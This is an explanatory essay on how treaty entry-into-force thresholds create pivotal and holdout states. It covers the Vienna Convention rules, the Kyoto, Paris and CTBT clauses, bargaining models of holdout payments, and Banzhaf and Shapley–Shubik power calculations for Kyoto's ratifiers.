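# Pivotal ratifiers and holdout leverage under treaty entry-into-force thresholds

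## How entry-into-force thresholds work and when a ratifier becomes decisive

An entry-into-force threshold is the condition that ratifications must meet before a treaty binds anyone. It appears in the treaty's final clauses and may require ratification by a set number of states, by states that together account for a set share of something such as greenhouse gas emissions, or by every state on a list. Economists call it a minimum participation rule. Negotiators include thresholds because many governments will restrain themselves only if others do too. But a government whose ratification the others need can then hold up the treaty for all of them, either to get something in return or because it would rather have no treaty. How serious this problem is depends on the wording of the clause and on which states are still willing to ratify.

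### From signature to entry into force

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention's entry in the treaty database LegaCarta describes it as a codification of customary law that was already binding.

Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign. A treaty can provide that signature alone expresses consent, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, by which a state establishes internationally that it consents to the treaty's obligations. Each state decides its own domestic procedure for ratifying. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBT), published by the Centre for International Law (1996), leaves this to each signatory's "constitutional processes",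 which in many countries include a vote in the legislature.

A vote at home changes nothing internationally until the government deposits its instrument of ratification, a formal document, with the depositary. ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the training centre of the International Labour Organization, explains who does this job. For a treaty with few parties it is usually the government of the country where the signing took place, and for a large one usually an international organisation or the UN Secretary-General. The depositary checks that the document is in order, informs the other states, and announces when enough instruments have arrived. In 2025, for instance, a notice from the United Nations announced that a convention on the judicial sale of ships would enter into force on 17 February 2026. (Acceptance, approval and accession, the last being the usual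 route for states that did not sign, establish consent just as ratification does.)

A state that has deposited its instrument before the threshold is met is called a contracting state. It has consented to be bound by the treaty but becomes a party only when the treaty enters into force. The threshold clause already has legal effect during this wait, because under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention the provisions on entry into force apply from the adoption of the text.

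Article 24 also provides that if a treaty has no clause on entry into force and the negotiating states agree on nothing else, it enters into force only once all of them have consented to be bound. Most thresholds are less demanding than this default. The Vienna Convention itself required 35 ratifications or accessions, far fewer than the number of eligible states, but still took from May 1969 to January 1980 to enter into force.

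Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The convention does not define undue delay, so a state that ratified promptly and then waited ten years for another state could argue that its duty had lapsed. How much protection the duty gives depends on the treaty's subject. A nuclear explosion by a signatory of a test ban would be hard to reconcile with Article 18, whereas a few more years of ordinary emissions by a signatory of a climate treaty probably would not breach it.

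Two further rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limit the effect of a threshold. Under Article 25, states may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which reduces some of the effect of a delay. Under Article 55, unless the treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because withdrawals reduce the number of parties below the threshold. A state therefore loses the leverage the threshold gave it once the treaty enters into force, although it may still be able to threaten withdrawal.

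### Counting, weighted and named-state thresholds

A counting threshold requires a set number of ratifications and treats all ratifiers alike. A weighted threshold gives each ratifier a weight, such as its share of emissions, and requires a minimum total. A named-state threshold requires ratification by every state on a list. Treaties can combine these, and the two climate agreements most relevant here both combine a count with a weight. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised and post-communist states, while the *Paris Agreement* of 2015 has every party set its own target. Both were adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Vienna Convention, included for comparison, uses only a count.

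| Kind of threshold | Clause | Ratifications needed | What fixes the weights or the list | Wait once the condition is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Vienna Convention, Article 84 | 35 states | Each state counts once | Until the 30th day |
| Counting and weighted | Kyoto Protocol, Article 25 | At least 55 parties to the UNFCCC, among them Annex I parties with at least 55% of all Annex I parties' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Figures that Annex I parties had reported by the day of adoption | Until the 90th day |
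| Counting and weighted | Paris Agreement, Article 21 | At least 55 parties to the UNFCCC, together accounting for an estimated 55% or more of global greenhouse gas emissions | The latest figures that parties had reported by the day of adoption | Until the 30th day |
| Named-state | CTBT, Article XIV | All 44 states in Annex 2 | The list in the treaty | 180 days, and never less than two years after opening for signature |

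The Kyoto and Paris clauses look similar but count different countries' emissions. Only emissions from Annex I states, the industrialised and post-communist countries listed in the UNFCCC, counted toward Kyoto's 55 per cent, whereas Paris counts every party's emissions. Ratification by China or India could therefore raise the number of parties to Kyoto but not the share of emissions counted toward its threshold.

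Both clauses also fix the weights at adoption, so a state's influence does not change with its emissions. Ukraine's ratification did not count toward Kyoto's 55 per cent, even though it took on an emission limit under the Protocol, because it was not among the 34 Annex I parties that had reported in time. To prevent double counting, both agreements also provide that an instrument deposited by the European Union does not add to those of its member states.

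The CTBT cannot enter into force until every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it, however many other states do. The listed states had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 disarmament negotiations. If the treaty is still not in force three years after opening for signature, a majority of the states that have ratified can ask for a conference, which decides by consensus on measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Article XIV gives that conference no power to remove a state from the list or waive its ratification.

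### Why negotiators want thresholds

A threshold makes ratification a conditional promise. A government that ratifies the Paris Agreement early takes on obligations only if at least 54 others, with enough emissions between them, also ratify. This assures the government that it will not act alone and helps it answer domestic critics who fear that it will.

The other purpose is to protect ratifiers from competitors outside the treaty. Suppose a country limits emissions from its steel industry while a rival exporter stays out. Some production may move to the rival, along with its emissions, and the country will have paid for a reduction that did not happen. Requiring a certain number of ratifications does little to prevent this, because fifty-five small states with hardly any steelworks could meet the threshold. Weights and lists let negotiators insist on the states whose absence would do most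 to defeat the treaty's purpose.

In a hypothetical example, ten identical states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 4, and each cut gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone therefore loses 3. If *k* states cut, each of them gains *k* − 4, which is positive when *k* is at least 5. No state wants to go first, but a treaty among five or more would leave every member better off.

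Now suppose the treaty enters into force when six states have ratified. If five have done so, the sixth gains 2 by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so it has good reason to ratify. Once the treaty is in force, a seventh state receives a benefit of 6 without joining and would be left with only 3 if it joined, so it stays out. It is a free rider, a state that remains outside an agreement because it enjoys the benefits without contributing. The law permits this, since under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented.

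Raise the threshold to ten and the free riding stops, because there is no longer any treaty to ride on unless everyone joins. All ten ratify and each gains 6. But each of the ten can now also sink the treaty. One of them might refuse to deposit its instrument until the other nine, who stand to gain 54 between them, offer it a share. That state is a holdout, a party that withholds a consent the others need. (The example assumes that the nine would not go off and conclude a smaller treaty of their own, which is a strong assumption.)

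A free rider hopes the treaty will enter into force without it, whereas a holdout's absence prevents entry into force. People often use both terms loosely for any state that has not joined. The remedies for the two problems conflict, since a higher threshold discourages free riders but increases the number of states that can hold out.

### Pivotal and indispensable ratifiers

A state's size does not make it obvious whether the state can hold out. *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, by the University of Caen economists Le Tensorer and Merlin, illustrates this with a company that has three shareholders, where a decision needs more than 50 per cent of the shares.

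Suppose shareholders A, B and C hold 51, 1 and 48 per cent. A decides everything alone, so B and C have no influence, although C owns 48 times as much as B. If the holdings change slightly, to 49, 2 and 49 per cent, nobody can decide alone but any two shareholders can, so B is exactly as powerful as each of the others. A shareholder's power therefore depends on the other holdings and the quota as well as on its own holding.

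Le Tensorer and Merlin call a voter decisive, or pivotal, if changing its vote changes the result. For treaties, a pivotal ratifier is a state whose ratification would turn an insufficient set of ratifiers into a sufficient one. Whether a state is pivotal therefore depends on which other states have ratified. In the 49/2/49 company, B is pivotal if only A has agreed, but not if both A and C have.

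A state is an indispensable ratifier if no available set of ratifiers can meet the threshold without it. This is a much stronger condition than being pivotal. In the 51/1/48 company, A is indispensable because B and C together reach only 49. In the 49/2/49 company, all three shareholders are pivotal in some combinations, but none is indispensable because any two can carry the decision. A shareholder there that demands too much can expect the others to proceed without it.

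The Paris Agreement shows that ratifiers can be pivotal without having much leverage. On 21 September 2016 the United Nations (2016) counted 60 ratifying countries, with a little over 47.5 per cent of global emissions. That was enough countries for the agreement to enter into force, but not enough emissions. India's ratification on 2 October brought the total to about 52 per cent, and on 5 October the UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016) announced that the agreement had met both conditions. According to the Climate Centre's *Surge of global support sends ParisAgreement over finish line in record time*, the ratifications that met the emissions threshold came from Austria, Bolivia, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Nepal, Portugal, Slovakia and the European Union. They were pivotal as a group but had little to bargain with, because Japan, with 3.8 per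 cent of emissions, had still to ratify and could have closed the gap by itself.

Whether a state is indispensable depends on the slack, meaning how much of the weight held by states still willing to ratify can be missing without blocking entry into force. In the earlier example of a company with holdings of 49, 2 and 49 per cent, if A permanently refuses to support the decision, only 51 per cent remains available and the slack shrinks to less than one percentage point. B and C then both become indispensable, even though B still holds only 2 per cent.

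Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol. On the official figures, the United States had 36.1 per cent of Annex I emissions. When it declined to ratify, the remaining states had 63.9 per cent, only 8.9 points above the 55 per cent threshold. Russia had 17.4 per cent, so the others could no longer meet the threshold without it. They could still meet it without Japan, which had 8.5 per cent, but only if nearly all of them ratified. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption (LegaCarta, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

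The CTBT has never had any slack, because each of the 44 states must ratify it, whatever its size and whatever the others do. Raising the quota in a weighted threshold has a similar effect. Le Tensorer and Merlin note that the closer the rule comes to unanimity, the more evenly it spreads power, because in the end every country can block. An even spread is less attractive than it sounds, because this is the power to prevent a treaty.

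An indispensable state has leverage only until it deposits its instrument of ratification. If it does so early, only the indispensable states that have not yet ratified still have leverage.

### Holdouts with a price and holdouts opposed to the treaty

A state whose ratification is indispensable can hold out, but its reasons for doing so vary. Some holdouts would join in return for something, such as money, easier terms or a concession on an unrelated matter, while others do not want the treaty at all.

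In the ten-state example with a threshold of ten, suppose nine states each face a cost of 4, as before, while the tenth faces a cost of 15. If all ten ratify, the tenth receives benefits of 10 and so loses 5. It will refuse to ratify without compensation, but the other nine gain 54 together, and any payment above 5 would bring it in. Even a state with a cost of 4 might demand such a payment, because the treaty cannot enter into force without it. If the tenth state's cost were 80, however, it would lose 70, which is more than the others gain together, so no payment out of the treaty's gains could make it ratify.

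Governments do not publish what they would accept in return for ratifying. A state may be unwilling to give up a weapons programme for any payment, and an election may change what a government will accept. A holdout that would ratify if offered enough and one that is set against the treaty look alike for a long time, because outsiders see only that neither has ratified. Both also have reasons to mislead. The first gains by sounding more hostile than it is, while the second may prefer to name conditions it expects nobody to meet, so that it avoids the blame for refusing outright.

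The best evidence of whether a state is holding out for concessions is usually how it responded to a serious offer from the others. If it ratified soon afterwards, it probably wanted concessions, although its other motives may also have changed. If it refused repeated offers, the other states have to consider whether they want a treaty that can enter into force without it.

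## Bargaining theory: what an indispensable party can demand

Suppose a group of states has ratified a treaty that needs one more ratification to enter into force, and only one state outside the group can supply it. The group would gain 40 from the treaty, and the missing state would lose 5 by joining. Any payment between 5 and 40 from the group to that state would leave both sides better off than having no treaty. Economists often assume that the two sides split the surplus equally. The surplus here is 35, so the group would pay the state 22.5, which covers the state's loss of 5 and leaves each side with a gain of 17.5.

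Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model supports the equal split without any appeal to fairness. Two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. Let δ be what one unit received a round later is worth today. *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009) restates the result that, if δ is the same for both parties, the party that offers first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9 the shares are 53 and 47 per cent, and they approach one half each as δ approaches 1.

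This result assumes that both sides are equally patient. If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by a fifth for the group but only a twentieth for the missing state, Rubinstein's model gives that state about four-fifths of the surplus, and the payment rises from 22.5 to about 33. A government in no hurry can therefore get more from governments that have promised their voters the treaty by a certain date.

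### What the price depends on

The group may not be left with nothing if the state refuses. Let *G* be what the group gains with the state on board, *R* what it could obtain without the state, and *c* the state's cost. Under an equal split, the payment is

*P* = *c* + (*G* − *R* − *c*)/2 = (*G* − *R* + *c*)/2.

The state has most leverage when *R* is zero, meaning that no other state can replace it and the group cannot avoid the clause. Suppose a second outsider could also complete the treaty at a cost of 5. The group could pay that state 5 and keep 35, so *R* is 35 and the payment to the first state falls to 5. Competition would lead to the same price, because if one outsider asked for 10, the other could offer to join for 9. If the second state's cost were 12, the price would settle somewhere between 5 and 12. If the second state announced that it would never ratify, the price would return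 to 22.5, much as the United States' refusal increased Russia's leverage under Kyoto.

The group might get round the clause by concluding a smaller treaty or applying the existing one provisionally, which would work like a partial substitute for the missing state. If this were worth 15 to the group, the payment to the missing state would fall to 15, and if it were worth 30, to 7.5. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta find a sharper drop in a model where one buyer needs objects from several sellers, as a developer needs plots of land. When a project without the last seller's object is worth more than half as much as the full project, the model has an equilibrium in which the buyer keeps the entire gain. The last seller cannot hold out because the buyer has good enough reason to build the smaller project instead.

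The others must also value the treaty. If *G* were 20, the payment would be 12.5, and if *G* were below 5, the group would not cover the state's cost.

The threat to stay out has to be credible too. Suppose the state would gain 5 from the treaty instead of losing 5, so that *c* is −5. The equal split still gives it a payment of 17.5, but its position is weaker than that suggests. If the group refuses to pay, a state that would lose 5 stays out, but one that would gain 5 does better by ratifying, so the group can dismiss its threat. Delay also hurts this state, because it goes without its own benefits while it waits. To get paid, its government has to persuade the others that it would rather lose the treaty than ratify for nothing. A hostile legislature can help it do so. Humphreys traces this idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

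A state that refuses may lose benefits outside the treaty. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), van Elteren and Kleshnina model a body that decides by consensus, as states do under the Antarctic Treaty. A member that would gain from blocking a proposal still lets it pass if the future cooperation it would lose is worth at least as much. In the example, if the missing state would lose 3 in its other dealings with the group by refusing, the payment under an equal split would fall from 22.5 to 21.

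A holdout may obtain a weaker treaty instead of a payment. In the same model, a proposer who faces a veto can ask for less, and the text can be no more demanding than the least willing member will accept, however few others share its objections. A weaker treaty can be worse for the other members than a payment would be, since the weaker terms may apply to everyone.

### Several holdouts and the advantage of being last

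Now suppose the treaty needs *k* more states, all indispensable and each with a cost of 5. The surplus is 40 − 5*k*. If the group and the *k* states split it equally, the group keeps (40 − 5*k*)/(*k* + 1), which is 17.5 with one such state, 10 with two and 4 with four. As *k* rises from one to four, the surplus shrinks from 35 to 20 and the group's share of it falls from a half to a fifth.

Cooperative game theory offers a reason for equal shares. One way to divide a joint gain is to give each party what its arrival adds. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) use a version of this rule in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, for countries that join or leave an agreement one at a time. When every party is indispensable, the whole gain comes from the last to arrive. Averaging over all possible orders of arrival gives the Shapley value, which in the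 example is the same equal share. Voting-power indices use similar reasoning for states with unequal weights. Grabisch and colleagues do not study entry-into-force thresholds, but they find that making it costly to leave an agreement can lead to larger stable agreements.

The order in which states join matters if the group pays each state as it joins, with no refund if the treaty later fails. Suppose there are two indispensable states, A and then B. When the group bargains with B, it has already spent whatever A received, and it still stands to gain 40 by bringing B in. B therefore gets 22.5, as if it were the only holdout, which leaves the group 17.5. The group can foresee this when it bargains with A, so the treaty is then worth only 17.5 to it. Subtracting A's cost of 5 leaves 12.5 to split, so A is paid 11.25. After costs, A gains 6.25 and B gains 17.5, so each state would rather join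 second.

| Indispensable states still to join | Total surplus | Group keeps if payments fall due on entry into force | Group keeps if it pays each state on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | No agreement |

With four states, the group expects to have only 0.625 left after dealing with the last three. This does not cover the cost of the first state it must approach, so the group never opens negotiations, even though the treaty would create a surplus of 20.

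Payments that fall due only on entry into force avoid this. Anything the group promises A then reduces what it can divide with B, and if each bargain leaves both sides with equal gains, A, B and the group all end up with 10. Treaty obligations already take effect only on entry into force, but a government may insist on receiving a trade concession or diplomatic support before it ratifies. Conditional payment also doesn't help much when there are very many holdouts. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta report that in a 2003 model by Cai, where sellers receive their money only when production goes ahead, the buyer's gain falls almost to zero as the number of sellers grows.

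Everyone has a reason to wait, because the last to settle can do best. In *The Hold-Out Problem*, Menezes and Pitchford (2000) consider a developer who wants to buy adjacent plots from different owners. If the developer knew what each plot was worth to its owner, it could make simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers at those values and keep the whole surplus. But an owner who could be the last to make an offer might capture the surplus instead, so owners may delay negotiating. In *A model of seller holdout* (2004), they show for two sellers that holdout requires complementarity, meaning the objects are worth more together than apart. More complementarity makes holdout more likely and increases the resulting loss. A named-state threshold is an extreme case of complementarity.

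Whether holdouts wreck a deal may depend on whether the sellers can see all the buyer's offers. In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, the buyer and sellers alternate offers, sellers are paid as soon as they agree, and the buyer can walk away. Suppose the project needs every seller's object, and the objects are worth nothing to the sellers if unsold. If all the sellers can see the buyer's offers, there is an equilibrium with almost no costly delay. The buyer offers every seller zero, all but one accept, and the remaining seller then gets about half the value of the project. The others accept zero because the buyer would walk away if more than one seller had not yet agreed.

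If each seller sees only its own offer, the buyer's threat to walk away is no longer credible, since the buyer may have secretly made other deals that give it a reason to stay. Negotiations then break down in the first round. Even with public offers, the model has other equilibria in which the parties fail to agree, so it shows only that they can avoid a holdout. Treaties combine the two conditions, because ratifications are public but governments often don't disclose what they offered in return for them.

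### The odds that everyone ratifies

A state may also fail to ratify for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as a lost election or a crowded legislative calendar. Suppose 44 states must all ratify, as under the CTBT, and each does so independently with probability 0.98. The chance that all ratify is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 0.41. If each state's probability is 0.95, the chance falls to about 0.10. A 50% chance would require a probability of about 0.984 for every state.

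Requiring slightly fewer ratifications makes entry into force much more likely. If any 40 of the 44 states were enough, and each ratified independently with probability 0.95, the chance of entry into force would be about 0.93.

These figures assume that each country's decision to ratify is independent of the others. Governments that respond to the same event, such as a nuclear accident or a war, may all ratify or all refuse, and the chance of getting all 44 could then be close to the chance of getting any given one. *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, a conference draft by Köke and Lange (2013), includes both independent and correlated decisions in a model of how high a threshold should be. The countries start out identical, but the preferences of whoever decides on ratification may shift after negotiations end. A higher threshold makes ratification more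 attractive to each country, because more of the others will cut emissions with it, but it also requires more countries to ratify.

In this model, the best threshold for a given level of commitment maximises the number of states required multiplied by the probability of reaching it. As in the earlier ten-state example, no state ratifies beyond the required number. If all the uncertainty comes from events that affect every country alike, the best threshold is full participation. If most of it comes from national events, a lower threshold can be better. For 44 states that each ratify with probability 0.95, the best threshold is 39, which gives an expected 38.2 ratifiers, while a threshold of 44 gives 4.6. This calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of the lower threshold, because it ignores that states are more willing to ratify under a higher one.

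Unanimity is even harder to reach when states know their own costs but not each other's. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each participant privately knows what the decision is worth to it, and these values are independent. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under mild conditions, the probability of reaching an efficient agreement goes to zero as the number of participants grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows agreement would be efficient.

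In a simplified case, each of twenty states has a cost of either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and a group of other states would gain 120 from the treaty. The twenty costs add up to 100 on average, so the treaty is usually worth having. But the group cannot tell which states have the low cost. If it pays 9 to every state that claims the high cost, all twenty will claim it, and the group will pay 180. If it offers every state less than 9, the treaty enters into force only if all twenty have the low cost, which has about a one in a million chance. Cleverer schemes can do better when there are few states. But as the number grows, each state can be more confident that exaggerating its cost will not block the treaty, so it has less reason to be honest.

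The theorem gives no figure for a treaty with 44 states. Its assumptions only partly fit international politics, because governments know a good deal about each other's economies and weapons programmes, and their costs are often correlated.

### Choosing the threshold

Unanimity can work, even without payments, if every state prefers the full treaty to none. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) models countries that each choose whether to emit a pollutant. Each country's emissions impose a harm of 1 on every country and benefit the emitter, and only the emitter knows whether its benefit is low or high. A government deciding whether to ratify weighs the chance that its ratification is pivotal, and so secures everyone else's cuts, against the chance that the treaty would enter into force anyway, in which case the government would give up its own emissions for very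 little in return.

With ten such countries and a threshold of ten, every ratification is pivotal. If the treaty fails and everyone emits, a country with a benefit of 8 gets 8 − 10 = −2. It gets zero if the treaty succeeds, so it ratifies, as does any country with a smaller benefit. But a country with a benefit of 12 gets 2 if the treaty fails, so it refuses, and one refusal defeats the treaty. When such high-benefit countries may exist and all countries ratify simultaneously, Kohnz finds that the best threshold is the lowest one that still gives low-benefit countries a reason to ratify. Sequential ratification produces a worse outcome in this case, because early decisions reveal information that leads some low-benefit countries to stay out.

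The best threshold therefore depends heavily on whether some states would refuse the treaty however many others joined, which negotiators may not know. But an earlier simulation study, *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993), found that the best ratification level is reasonably robust to changes in circumstances, and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Kohnz notes that the best level in those simulations, as a share of all countries, varies little with the number of countries or the cost parameter but is sensitive to how benefits are distributed. Large numbers hurt in Mailath and Postlewaite's setting because a single refusal blocks agreement. Under a partial threshold, a few refusals don't stop the treaty from entering into force, and the share of countries willing to ratify probably becomes easier to predict as the number of countries grows.

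Being pivotal can also put pressure on a state. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) assumes that members of a club cannot pay each other to participate, so a state whose participation is needed cannot demand payment for joining. It must choose between the agreement and no agreement, and it therefore sometimes joins when it would otherwise have free-ridden. Harstad cites Russia's position under Kyoto as an example. He finds that the minimum participation requirement should be higher when members are alike and each one's participation greatly benefits the others. He has also argued that clubs may want to prohibit side payments, because bargaining over them can cause conflict and delay when preferences are private. A club with common institutions might be able to enforce such a ban, but governments that deal with each other on trade, security and aid could easily evade it.

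Harstad reports that only nine of the 297 environmental treaties listed by Scott Barrett in 2003 had no minimum participation rule. It is not obvious why states that expect to stay outside a treaty would agree to such a rule. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models the choice as a three-stage game in which countries choose the threshold, decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. In equilibrium, they choose a threshold that sustains an agreement among some but not all of them. Future outsiders have a reason to accept it because they benefit from cuts that others make. In the earlier example of ten identical states, where a cut costs 4 and gives every state a benefit of 1, an outsider gets 6 with a threshold of six and nothing without a threshold.

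An outsider would prefer the highest threshold that can be met without it. If nine of the ten states must ratify, the tenth gets 9, compared with 6 if all ten join. The nine members gain only 5 each, and the total gain falls from 60 to 54. They would prefer a threshold of ten, but if they believe the tenth state will refuse, a treaty among nine is better than none. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find similar outcomes among unequal countries. Requiring full participation would be efficient, but a country with bargaining power over the rule may secure one, before anyone signs, that lets it free-ride.

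In *Sign, then Ratify*, Thoron (2006) concludes that a threshold has its whole effect during negotiation. A coalition's "threshold value", or T-value, is the expected outcome of its member states' negotiation over how to share a common target, given how many of them must ratify. These T-values determine which states sign and what target they adopt. The threshold can help a leading coalition signal its commitment and so attract more signatories. It has no effect on ratification, because in this model a state always does better by refusing to sign than by signing and then refusing to ratify.

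That premise does not always hold. The United States signed both Kyoto and the CTBT but has ratified neither. Governments can change after signature, and legislatures may object to terms that their negotiators accepted. Kohnz allows for new information at this stage, as do Köke and Lange. A state can become indispensable, or demand more, after the others have settled the text. Reopening the text would be difficult, so the other states then have to offer it something through the treaty's implementing rules or on an unrelated matter.

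## Voting-power calculations: who was decisive under Kyoto, the test ban and Paris

How much a holdout can demand depends on how easily the other states can bring the treaty into force without it. Voting-power indices measure this by counting how often, across every combination of states that might ratify, a given state's ratification decides whether the treaty enters into force. The indices come from the study of committees and elections, but they also suit entry-into-force clauses, which divide all possible sets of ratifiers into sufficient and insufficient ones.

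### How the indices count

Suppose *n* states could ratify, and call any set of them a coalition. Each state is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. Let *d* be the number of insufficient coalitions for which a particular state is pivotal, or decisive, and let *W* be the number of sufficient coalitions.

The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965, comes in two versions. The absolute version divides *d* by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of combinations of the other states. This equals the chance that the state is decisive if every other state decides by tossing a coin. The normalised version divides *d* by the sum of all states' *d* values, so the shares add up to 100 per cent.

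The Shapley–Shubik index, introduced in 1954, is based on states ratifying one after another in random order. A state's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which its ratification is the one that meets the threshold. This is again the Shapley value, for a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

In 1971 James Coleman distinguished two kinds of power. The power to prevent action is *d*/*W*, the proportion of sufficient coalitions that would fail without the state. The power to initiate action is *d*/(2ⁿ − *W*), the proportion of insufficient coalitions that would become sufficient if the state joined. The power to prevent action is always 1 for an indispensable ratifier, so it comes closest to measuring a holdout's leverage.

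### Kyoto with five players

The table gives the official emission shares from the UNFCCC lists for Kyoto and Paris. The EU figures are totals for 15 member states under Kyoto and 28 under Paris.

| | Kyoto: % of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions, 1990 | Paris: % of reported greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 17.89 |
| European Union | 24.2 | 12.08 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 7.53 |
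| Japan | 8.5 | 3.79 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 1.95 |
| Poland | 3.0 | Included in EU |
| Australia | 2.1 | 1.46 |
| China | Not counted | 20.09 |
| India | Not counted | 4.10 |
| Brazil | Not counted | 2.48 |
| South Korea | Not counted | 1.85 |
| All others | 5.4 | 26.78 |

Kyoto's emissions condition is simple enough to work through by hand with five players: the EU, the United States, Russia, Japan and a bloc of all the other Annex I states. The bloc has 13.8 per cent of Annex I emissions. Treating it as one player is a simplification, since Canada, Poland and its other members had no reason to ratify or refuse together. The requirement of 55 ratifying parties can be ignored, because developing countries with no emission limits could easily supply the numbers.

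The five players can form 32 coalitions, of which 14 reach 55 per cent. The United States is decisive for ten of the 16 possible combinations of the other four players. Four others fall short even with the United States: the empty one, Russia alone, Japan alone and the bloc alone. The last two reach the threshold without it: the EU, Russia and the bloc, with 55.4 per cent, and all four players, with 63.9 per cent.

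Russia is decisive when it joins any of four coalitions: the United States and Japan; the United States and the bloc; the EU and the bloc; or the EU, Japan and the bloc. The United States is decisive for ten coalitions, the EU for six, the bloc for four and Japan for two. Including Russia's four, the total is 26, so Russia's normalised Banzhaf share is 4/26, or about 15 per cent.

| Player | Emissions (%) | Times decisive | Banzhaf share (%) | Shapley–Shubik (%) | Power to prevent (%) | Power to initiate (%) |
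|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 10 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 71 | 56 |
| European Union | 24.2 | 6 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 43 | 33 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 4 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 29 | 22 |
| Bloc of other states | 13.8 | 4 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 29 | 22 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 14 | 11 |

At this stage, the treaty can enter into force without any one player, even the United States, if all the others ratify. Russia and the bloc have equal voting power because the 3.6-point difference in their weights never changes which coalitions reach the quota.

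### After the United States and Australia stayed out

Without the United States, the four remaining players hold 63.9 per cent, and only two of their 16 coalitions are sufficient. Both include the EU, Russia and the bloc, so all three are indispensable and each has a third of the Banzhaf power. Japan has none, because its ratification never changes the result. Russia's Banzhaf share roughly doubles, and its power to prevent action rises from 29 to 100 per cent, although neither its emissions nor the clause has changed.

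Japan's score of zero is misleading because it results from treating the smaller states as a bloc. On the unrounded figures, the EU, Russia and the entire bloc together exceed the threshold by only about a third of a percentage point. The bloc consists of 16 states, which can ratify in 65,536 combinations. If the EU and Russia ratify, about 50,000 of those combinations are enough with Japan but only 48 without it, and all 48 include Canada, Poland, Australia, Romania and the Czech Republic. Once the 16 states decide separately, Japan is therefore decisive in more than 99 per cent of sufficient coalitions, almost as many as Russia.

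Australia's absence then made Japan indispensable. The *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010) dates Australia's ratification to 12 December 2007, nearly three years after the Protocol entered into force. Without the US share and Australia's 2.1 per cent, 61.8 per cent was available. This was 6.8 points above the threshold, so the Protocol could not enter into force without Japan's 8.5 per cent.

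In the simplified game, the EU, Russia, Japan and the reduced bloc are now all indispensable, and each has a quarter of the power. Japan is now indispensable however the smaller states are grouped. The bloc is indispensable only because its members are grouped together, since none of them was indispensable alone. Even if Canada and Poland had both refused, the rest would still have reached 55 per cent.

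When Australia leaves, Russia's Banzhaf share falls from a third to a quarter, but its Coleman power to prevent action stays at 100 per cent because it can still block the treaty completely. The fall in the Banzhaf share makes some sense as a forecast of how indispensable states would divide a joint gain, since Japan can now claim part of it too. But it is wrong as a measure of the ability to block.

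The order of ratification changes the result again. Once the EU, Japan and the bloc have deposited their instruments, only Russia can complete the threshold, so it holds all the remaining voting power. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, likewise describe entry into force as having depended on Russia in the end. Voting-power indices cannot measure the concessions that Russia and Japan obtained.

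### Published studies of Kyoto

After the United States announced its withdrawal in 2001, Wagner and Höhne (2001), in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*, applied the Banzhaf index to Kyoto's entry-into-force clause. They found that the United States had more voting power than its emission share suggested, while every other Annex I party had less. The five-player game gives the same result, except for the artificial bloc.

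*Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?* (Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin 2005, first circulated in 2004) also found that the rule favoured the United States, and that the EU counterbalanced US power by acting as a single bloc. It concluded that both Japan and Russia gained from the US withdrawal, although Japan gains only when the smaller states decide separately, not in the five-player game.

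Le Tensorer and Merlin report that, with every country deciding alone, the United States had 50.84 per cent of the Banzhaf power with 35.02 per cent of emissions, while Russia had 9.24 per cent of the power with 16.62 per cent of emissions. Counting the EU as one player reduced the US share of power to 41.44 per cent.

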